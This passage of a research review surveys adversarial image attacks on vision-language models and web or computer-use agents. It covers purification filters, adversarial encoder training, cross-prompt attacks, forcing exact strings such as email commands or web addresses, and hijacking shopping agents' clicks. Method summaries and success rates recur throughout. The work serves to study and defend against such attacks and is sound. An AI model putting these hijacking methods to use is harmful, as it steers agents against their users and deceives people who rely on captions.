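A provider can try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the model. Jia and colleagues tested six ways of doing this, with 100 pairs for each of six commercial models:

| Treatment | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Reducing each colour channel to 16 levels | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Smoothing by total-variation minimisation | 56.7% | 73.7% |
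| ComDefend, a trained cleaning network | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter over 3 × 3 pixels | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO, another trained cleaning network | 38.2% | 58.7% |

JPEG compression, which many images undergo anyway, makes little difference. Even the best treatment leaves IAU-FOA with a success rate above 50%. The median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value in its neighbourhood, does almost as well as the trained networks. An attacker who knows the filter could include it in the optimisation, so the success rates in the table may be too low for that case.

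At a mild setting, DiffPure reduced M-Attack-V2's success from 99% to 72% on GPT-4o and from 67% to 20% on Claude 3.7. At a strong setting, success fell to between 6% and 8% on these two models and Gemini 2.5. But the strong setting comes close to generating a new image, so it could also remove details that an honest user is asking about.

### Training the encoder to resist attacks

Adversarial training changes the encoder itself. At each step, the developer first looks for the altered images that do the most harm, then adjusts the encoder's weights θ to reduce it:

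minimise over θ the average of [the largest loss L(θ, x_adv) with ‖x_adv − x‖∞ ≤ ε]

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine two losses in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*. One keeps the features of the altered image close to the original encoder's features for the clean image. The other keeps the altered image closer to its own caption than to the most similar wrong caption, by a margin of 0.2 in cosine similarity. If the two similarities were 0.30 and 0.25, the difference would be only 0.05, so training would continue to push them apart.

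The team put the resulting encoder, DAFT, into the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 without retraining the rest of the model. The attacks were untargeted and white-box. The table gives average CIDEr scores for captions on two data sets and average accuracy on four sets of questions about images. FARE, an earlier method, uses only the first kind of loss.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, ε = 2 | Captions, ε = 4 | Answers, clean | Answers, ε = 4 |
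|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 102.4 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 55.3% | 0.4% |
| FARE | 82.7 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 48.1% | 23.6% |
| DAFT | 80.8 | 41.5 | 32.7 | 47.5% | 24.5% |

With either hardened encoder, the model keeps much of its performance under attack but does considerably worse on clean images. The drop is largest for questions about text in pictures, where DAFT reduced accuracy on clean images from 45.3% to 25.2%. A commercial provider might not accept such a loss in a model that has to read receipts or screenshots.

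These results don't show how often an attacker could still get a chosen description. Their perturbation budgets are also well below the ε = 16 used against commercial models. In the earlier tests on LLaVA, hardening the encoder no longer stopped most targeted captions at ε = 8.

### Models that remain untested

None of these papers tests Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra or the Gemini 4 models. Extrapolating from earlier versions is risky because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models show opposite trends. The evidence on input filters is older still, since the most recent models tested with DiffPure are GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5.

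Zhao and colleagues warn that providers update the models behind their services, so success rates may shift for later versions. They identify the version of o3 they tested as o3-2025-04-16, which lets others repeat the test for as long as OpenAI offers that version. When a provider changes a model without changing its name, a later team can't tell whether a different result comes from the attack or the model.

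## Does a changed description amount to control of the model's behaviour?

When BLIP-2 captioned the altered picture of an avocado armchair as a pencil drawing of a sports car, the attacker had changed its answer to one question. An attacker may want much more, such as making the model keep up a false account through a whole conversation, give a working web address or make a purchase. Behavioural control means that the victim model reliably says or does what the attacker specified, even under prompts the attacker did not choose.

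### Six demands on an attack

The table lists what an attacker might demand, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Demand | Example | Can target similarity detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the target's main object | The response mentions a sports car | Usually, by comparison with the clean baseline |
| Describe the target scene | The response describes a hand-drawn sketch of a Porsche 911 | Partly, because CLIP can miss swapped roles, wrong numbers and negation |
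| Answer follow-up questions consistently | Asked what it could be used for, the model talks about driving, not sitting | No, because a consistent answer need not resemble the target text |
| Hold under other prompts | The model still sees a car when a user asks for a list of the furniture | Only if someone repeats the test with other prompts |
| Produce an exact string | The response contains a working web address | No, because a useless near miss can score almost as high |
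| Cause a chosen action | A shopping agent buys the attacker's product | No, because the score covers the text and not what happens next |

An attack can meet a harder demand without meeting the easier ones. For example, it can make a model give the attacker's answer, "unknown", to every question without making it describe a scene. It can also make an agent click on the wrong product without making it describe that product wrongly.

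Attacks on current commercial models often get the target's main object into the description, but less often the whole scene. The evidence that attacks can meet the other demands comes mostly from older models and from attackers with more access to the model.

### Follow-up questions

Zhao and colleagues (2023) show conversations in which a false description affected later answers. They asked MiniGPT-4 "Can you tell me what is the interesting point of this image?" and then whether the scene was common in normal life. With unaltered images, the model described the picture and answered the second question sensibly. With an altered image and the target "A robot is playing in the field", its answers to both questions related to the robot. The model also added details not in the target text.

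These conversations are examples the team chose, so they show that the effect can last beyond one answer but not how often it does.

They also leave open why it lasts. When the model writes its second answer a₂, its context contains the altered image, both questions and its own first answer:

p(a₂ | x_adv, c₁, a₁, c₂)

The altered image may still make the model treat the scene as containing a robot. But the first answer, a₁, already mentions a robot, and a language model tends to stay consistent with what it has written, so the second answer might be the same even if the image no longer had any effect. Asking the follow-up question in a new conversation, without a₁, would distinguish the two explanations.

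Another example in the paper suggests that an attack can change more than the wording of one answer. The team applied GradCAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image most relevant to a question, to the VLM Img2Prompt. The clean image showed a teddy bear on a skateboard in the road, and the target text described a black and white bird in snow. For a question about what the bear was playing with, GradCAM highlighted the skateboard in the clean image but irrelevant background in the altered one. When the team used the target text as the question, GradCAM highlighted similar regions in the altered image and in a generated picture of the bird. This is a single case, and the paper notes that GradCAM has known limitations.

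Target similarity is a poor measure of whether the model's answers to follow-up questions fit the target. If a user asks whether the car in the drawing is moving, "No" is consistent with the target description, "a hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911", but not very similar to it. A better test would ask the model the same questions about a real picture of the target and compare the two sets of answers.

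### Prompts the attacker did not choose

Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, measured how well one altered image works under many prompts. They had white-box access to OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP and used a budget of ε = 16. An attempt counted as a success only if the output exactly matched the target text. Their usual target was "unknown", chosen because it is not a common answer in vision-language tasks.

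The simplest attack adjusts the image until the model gives the target text in response to one prompt. A stronger version uses ten prompts in turn. The paper's own method, CroPA, also alters the prompts during the optimisation, but in the opposite direction:

minimise over Δ, and maximise over Γ, the loss L(x + Δ, c + Γ, t)

Here L is low when the model is likely to write the target text t, Δ is the change to the image, and Γ is a change to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the language model. The image has to work even when the attacker has chosen Γ to make the prompt as resistant as possible. The team tested with ordinary prompts, without Γ.

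These are the success rates on OpenFlamingo for the target "unknown". The last column comes from *Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the experiment with the original code.

| Attack | General questions | Questions about the particular image | Classification | Captioning | Average | Average when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 24% | 39% | 21% | 5% | 22% | 29% |
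| Ten prompts | 67% | 86% | 64% | 31% | 62% | 61% |
| CroPA with ten prompts | 92% | 98% | 70% | 34% | 74% | 77% |

An image optimised for one prompt usually failed with others, even though the attacker had full access to the model. A success rate measured with a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about what happens when users ask something else. Optimising the image for ten prompts made the attack generalise much better, and using more than ten added little.

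Success varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. CroPA almost always worked when the prompt was a question, but only about a third of the time when the prompt asked for a caption. Success also depended on the target text, in ways that are hard to explain. The average success rate was 87% for "metaphor", a strange reply to any question about a picture, but 55% for "not sure", a natural one.

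The rest of the context can weaken the attack too. OpenFlamingo accepts example images before the one it is asked about, but the attacker had optimised the perturbation without any. Adding two examples lowered CroPA's average success rate from 74% to 70% in the original experiment and from 77% to 66% in the repeat, where success on captioning fell from 42% to 3%.

Mittal and colleagues improved CroPA's attack on BLIP-2 by starting it from a perturbation produced by an image-matching attack like the one from 2023. For two of the five targets in their table, "unknown" and "I am sorry", the original CroPA's results on BLIP-2 are identical to those on OpenFlamingo to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error. For the other three targets, the new starting point raised the average success rate by 6 to 8 percentage points and the success rate on captioning by 15 to 25 points.

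For the target "bomb", the better starting point raised the CLIP similarity between the perturbation and the target text only from 21.8 to 23.1, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The success rate rose from 84% to 93%, so CLIP similarity was a poor guide to the size of the improvement.

Making a model repeat the same text for every prompt is different from making it answer as if the image showed something else. A model that identifies a car as a Porsche should answer "two" when asked how many doors it has and "Germany" when asked where its maker is based. CroPA would make it answer "unknown" to both. This could hide what a photograph shows, which the CroPA paper suggests as a way to protect private images, but it couldn't make the model's answers to different questions fit the same false scene.

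Attacks that match images in embedding space may be better at making the model respond as if the image showed the false scene, because they are optimised without a prompt. The same visual tokens reach the language model whatever the user asks. CroPA's results can't show whether this is true, because its perturbations are optimised to produce particular output words.

### Exact strings

Schlarmann and Hein showed in 2023 that an attacker with white-box access could force OpenFlamingo to output an exact sentence. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues ran a larger test on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. They used six target strings, including an insult, advice to sell stocks, an invitation to visit a web address and a command to send an email. They tried each string on 25 images with 10,000 optimisation steps, and counted an attempt as successful if the output contained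 the whole string.

The team compared the original CLIP encoder with encoders hardened by either FARE (the paper's own method) or TeCoA, which trains the encoder to classify altered images correctly. The attacker had white-box access in every case.

| Vision encoder in LLaVA | Success at ε = 2 | Success at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100% | 100% |
| TeCoA, hardened at ε = 2 | 0% | 3.3% |
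| FARE, hardened at ε = 2 | 0% | 2.0% |
| TeCoA, hardened at ε = 4 | 0% | 0% |
| FARE, hardened at ε = 4 | 0% | 0% |

With the original encoder, the attacker could completely control the model's sentence by making changes to the picture that a user would hardly notice. The target sentences were unrelated to most of the pictures. For example, when given an altered photograph of a train, LLaVA wrote that financial markets were crashing.

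The zeros are strong evidence, but each comes from 150 attempts, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%, even if the attempts were independent. The test also stopped at ε = 4, and other researchers found that most targeted captions got past a hardened encoder at ε = 8.

With the original encoder and 500 steps, the success rate at ε = 2 fell from 100% to 59.3%. It ranged from 7 of 25 images for the email command to all 25 for the insult. At ε = 4, the attack succeeded with every string on every image after 500 steps.

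A near miss is useless when the target is a web address. The one in the test ends in a code of eight apparently random characters. Suppose an attack got each character right with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The average code would be 90% correct, but the share of working addresses would be only

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

A partial match can raise the cosine similarity, so it could be high for a response that sends nobody to the attacker's page. Even a cosine of 1 wouldn't prove that the address works. CLIP's text encoder converts its input to lower case, as Radford and colleagues describe, so two addresses that differ only in capitalization have the same embedding, although some link-shortening services treat them as different addresses.

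CLIP similarity can also overstate an attack's success when the target resembles a true caption. One target was a false report of severe side effects after a vaccination, which the team paired with photographs of patients and syringes. LLaVA with a hardened encoder described one of these photographs as a woman in a hospital bed with a nurse. The attack failed completely, but the CLIP similarity between this description and the target would probably be fairly high.

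An exact-match test is easy to run and needs no judge, but it works better for addresses and commands than for claims that an attacker could phrase in many ways.

### White-box and black-box access

None of these exact-string results shows that an attacker without access to a model's weights could do the same. Luo and colleagues tried CroPA's images on other models. The success rate was near zero between models with very different designs and about 10% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which are closely related but use different language models.

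Attacks transfer between models much more easily when they only need to spoil a caption. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA images that they had altered to ruin the captions of OpenFlamingo, which has the same CLIP encoder. LLaVA's CIDEr score fell from about 116 to 26. Images altered to ruin LLaVA's captions lowered OpenFlamingo's score from about 80 to 8. These drops don't show that an attacker could choose the new caption.

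Mittal and colleagues reported only untargeted results when they tested transfer between models, counting any failure to give the correct output as a success. They reasoned that VLMs combine images and text so differently that targeted success rates would be hard to compare. This choice may make the comparison fairer, but the transfer results are then not evidence of control.

The evidence on images that override a model's safety training is also mainly white-box, and doesn't establish that such images transfer reliably between models.

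An exact string is probably harder to transfer between models than a description because it depends on the language model as well as the vision encoder. If two encoders both represent the image as a car, both language models can output a description of a car, even if the wording differs. To output the same eight-character code, both would have to turn the altered visual tokens into the same unlikely sequence.

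### When an agent acts on a false caption

A web agent is a program in which a language model or VLM reads web pages and decides what to click or type. Its actions directly test whether an attacker controls the model, because one can check what happened on the site. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah et al., 2024) presents 200 such tests in VisualWebArena, a set of working websites for shopping, classified ads and forum posts.

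In each test, a user gave the agent an ordinary task. The attacker was another user of the site, such as a seller, and could alter only their own picture, by about ε = 16. The picture took up less than 5% of the page. A script checked the final state of the site, and in some tests the agent's answer, to see whether the attacker had achieved a specified goal. The team kept only tasks that the best agent could complete without an attack, and started each run on the page with the altered picture.

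Some agents use a separate model to caption the pictures on a page. Wu and colleagues attacked an open captioner with white-box access and, separately, altered pictures using only CLIP surrogates. They counted a caption as adversarial if an agent that followed it perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal. These are the results with GPT-4o as the model that chose the actions:

| Attack | Access | Adversarial captions | Attacker's goal achieved |
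|---|---|---|---|
| Open captioner | White-box for the captioner, black-box for GPT-4o | 92% | 31% |
| CLIP surrogates, with GPT-4o writing the captions | Black-box | 38% | 19% |
| CLIP surrogates, no captions | Black-box | Not applicable | 10% |

The attack on the open captioner controlled almost every caption but less than a third of the outcomes. If every success came through an adversarial caption, then

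share of successful attacks = share of adversarial captions × share of those captions that lead to the goal

and the last factor is 0.31/0.92 = 0.34 for the open captioner and 0.19/0.38 = 0.50 for GPT-4o's own captions. Success rates for descriptions, including those for the newest commercial models, measure only the first factor. They can't tell us how often an agent would act on the description.

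The last factor also depends on the model that reads the captions. The same attack on the captioner achieved the attacker's goal in 67% of cases with the older GPT-4V and 31% with GPT-4o. Since the captioner was the same, most of the difference probably comes from how the two models used its captions. The team's best guess is that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources.

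The 10% in the last row shows how much weaker an attack can become when the altered picture is a small part of a screenshot. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, the attack succeeded in 13% of cases when the picture was small and the page also had text describing what the picture really showed. It succeeded in 55% when the picture was eight times as large relative to the page and there was no such text. Tests on single images, with nothing else for the model to read, may therefore overstate the risk to an agent that sees whole pages.

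Adding a second model to check the agent's work lowered the success rate of the captioner attack from 31% to 25% when the checker did not see the false caption. When the attacker fooled the checker too, adding it raised the rate to 36%, because the checker approved more bad actions and sometimes rejected good ones.

These black-box results are more than two years old. Attacks based on CLIP surrogates have since become much stronger, but agents have changed too, so neither 10% nor 19% is a good estimate for an agent built on a current model.

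### Attacks aimed at the action itself

Later work moved from captions to the commands that agents execute. *MIP against Agent* (2025) introduced altered image patches that target agents operating a whole computer from screenshots. *AgentHijack* (2026) also studies computer-use agents. Its attacker controls one visible region of a web page and trains a patch for the agent's particular model. An attack counts as a success only if it puts the computer in the state the attacker wanted, such as with a changed configuration file or a stopped service, and not if the agent merely announces the action.

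*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results. It studies agents that choose among labelled items on a page, such as products in a shop. In one example, the model first writes that the user wants a carpet, then selects element A and the action "click". The agent's software keeps only the label and the action.

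Target similarity would be almost useless for judging whether an attack changed the agent's purchase. Two responses could differ only in whether they say "A" or "B". Their CLIP embeddings would be nearly identical, but the agent would buy a different carpet. Two responses with entirely different reasoning would lead to the same purchase if both ended with the same label.

The correct label also changes when the site rearranges its products. An attack that always makes the model choose A will select somebody else's carpet once the attacker's carpet has become item C. The attack by Han and colleagues, WebMirage, therefore optimises the altered picture over many rearranged pages, each with its own correct label. It raises the probability only of the tokens that the software uses:

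minimise the average of −log p(token | earlier tokens, page)

taken over those tokens and over the rearranged pages. This reduced the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5. Success rose from 70.4% to 91.9%, because the optimiser no longer had to force the model to write a long explanation that the software would discard.

The team tested 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test shop. They inserted the altered pictures only in their own browser, so no real shop received them. An attempt counted as a success if the agent clicked on the attacker's item in the browser. They used only tasks in which the agent had chosen a different item without the attack. The average success rate was 91.9%, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier attack.

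One of those earlier attacks, adapted from Wu and colleagues, altered the picture so that the model's explanation would name the attacker's item as the best match. On the public websites, the browser clicked on that item in only about 15% of cases. When the products were rearranged, the rate was at most 5.5%.

WebMirage remained effective under changes that the attacker did not control. When Han and colleagues had GPT-5.5 paraphrase each user request in 30 ways, the success rate fell from 94.1% to 89.8%. In full runs on the public sites, the agent SeeAct selected the attacker's item in 90.0% of cases and completed the purchase or booking in 86.9%. Most of the failures came from pop-ups, login pages and pages that didn't load.

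For all these results, the attacker needed white-box access to the agent's model and software while preparing the picture. The models were open and fairly old, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. Pictures made for one model succeeded 81% to 94% of the time on closely related models, but only 4.5% to 24% of the time on models from other families.

Han and colleagues also measured how likely each of those other models was to write the attacker's command. The likelihood rose in every case, even when the action rarely changed. With pictures made for LLaVA-1.5 and tested on OpenFlamingo, the negative log-likelihood fell from 1.305 to 0.392. If this is an average per token, as in the attack's own objective, the typical probability of a token in the command rose from e^(−1.305) = 27% to e^(−0.392) = 68%. But OpenFlamingo's browser made the attacker's click in 23.8% of cases. A continuous score can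 move much closer to the target without a matching change in behaviour, and target similarity has the same problem.

### False perception and obedience

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy an undamaged second-hand chair. If an altered photograph makes the model describe a broken chair as intact, the agent may buy it while still following the user's instructions. The attacker profits from the false description without giving the model any command. If the photograph instead makes the agent email the user's address to the seller, the agent has carried out the attacker's instruction in place of the user's, which is closer to obedience.

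Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of goal. In "illusioning", the attacker wants the agent to get a fact wrong, such as an item's colour, material or price. In "goal misdirection", the attacker wants it to do something else, such as add an item to the cart or leave a comment. The overall success rates combine the two, so the 31% for GPT-4o is not the rate at which attackers got the agent to pursue a different goal.

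For false perception, changing a description is already serious, because the damage depends on who or what relies on it. A moderation system might approve a forbidden picture, or a person who can't see the image might trust a false caption. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the VLM UniDiffuser described an altered painting of an American football player as a man in an astronaut suit riding a horse on the moon. UniDiffuser can also draw pictures from text, so the false description affected the pictures and captions it generated next, without any part of the process needing to follow a command.

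The same paper suggests that attackers might inject malicious code or manipulate robots through a VLM, but it didn't test either. Its attacks assume that the altered image reaches the model directly as a file. A robot's camera would photograph the scene in changing light and from changing distances, which might destroy the perturbation.

An agent may also have other information that contradicts a false perception. For example, a product page usually has a title and a written description, and such text made the attack less effective in Wu and colleagues' simulation. A system that relies on the picture alone is more vulnerable to the attack.

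The exact-string and WebMirage experiments show something closer to obedience, though the model does not read an instruction in the image and decide to follow it. These attacks search for pixels that make certain output tokens likely, and can succeed even if the model would still describe the picture correctly. The attack on the captioner in Wu and colleagues' tests works differently. The image makes the captioner write text that GPT-4o then reads and may act on.

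WebMirage's control over the agent was also narrower than its 91.9% result suggests. When the attacker's item was visible but irrelevant to what the user wanted, the agent chose it in only 1.8% to 3.0% of cases. The picture could make the agent choose the attacker's carpet over other suitable ones, which may be all a dishonest seller needs, but it rarely made the agent buy a carpet for someone who had asked for something else.
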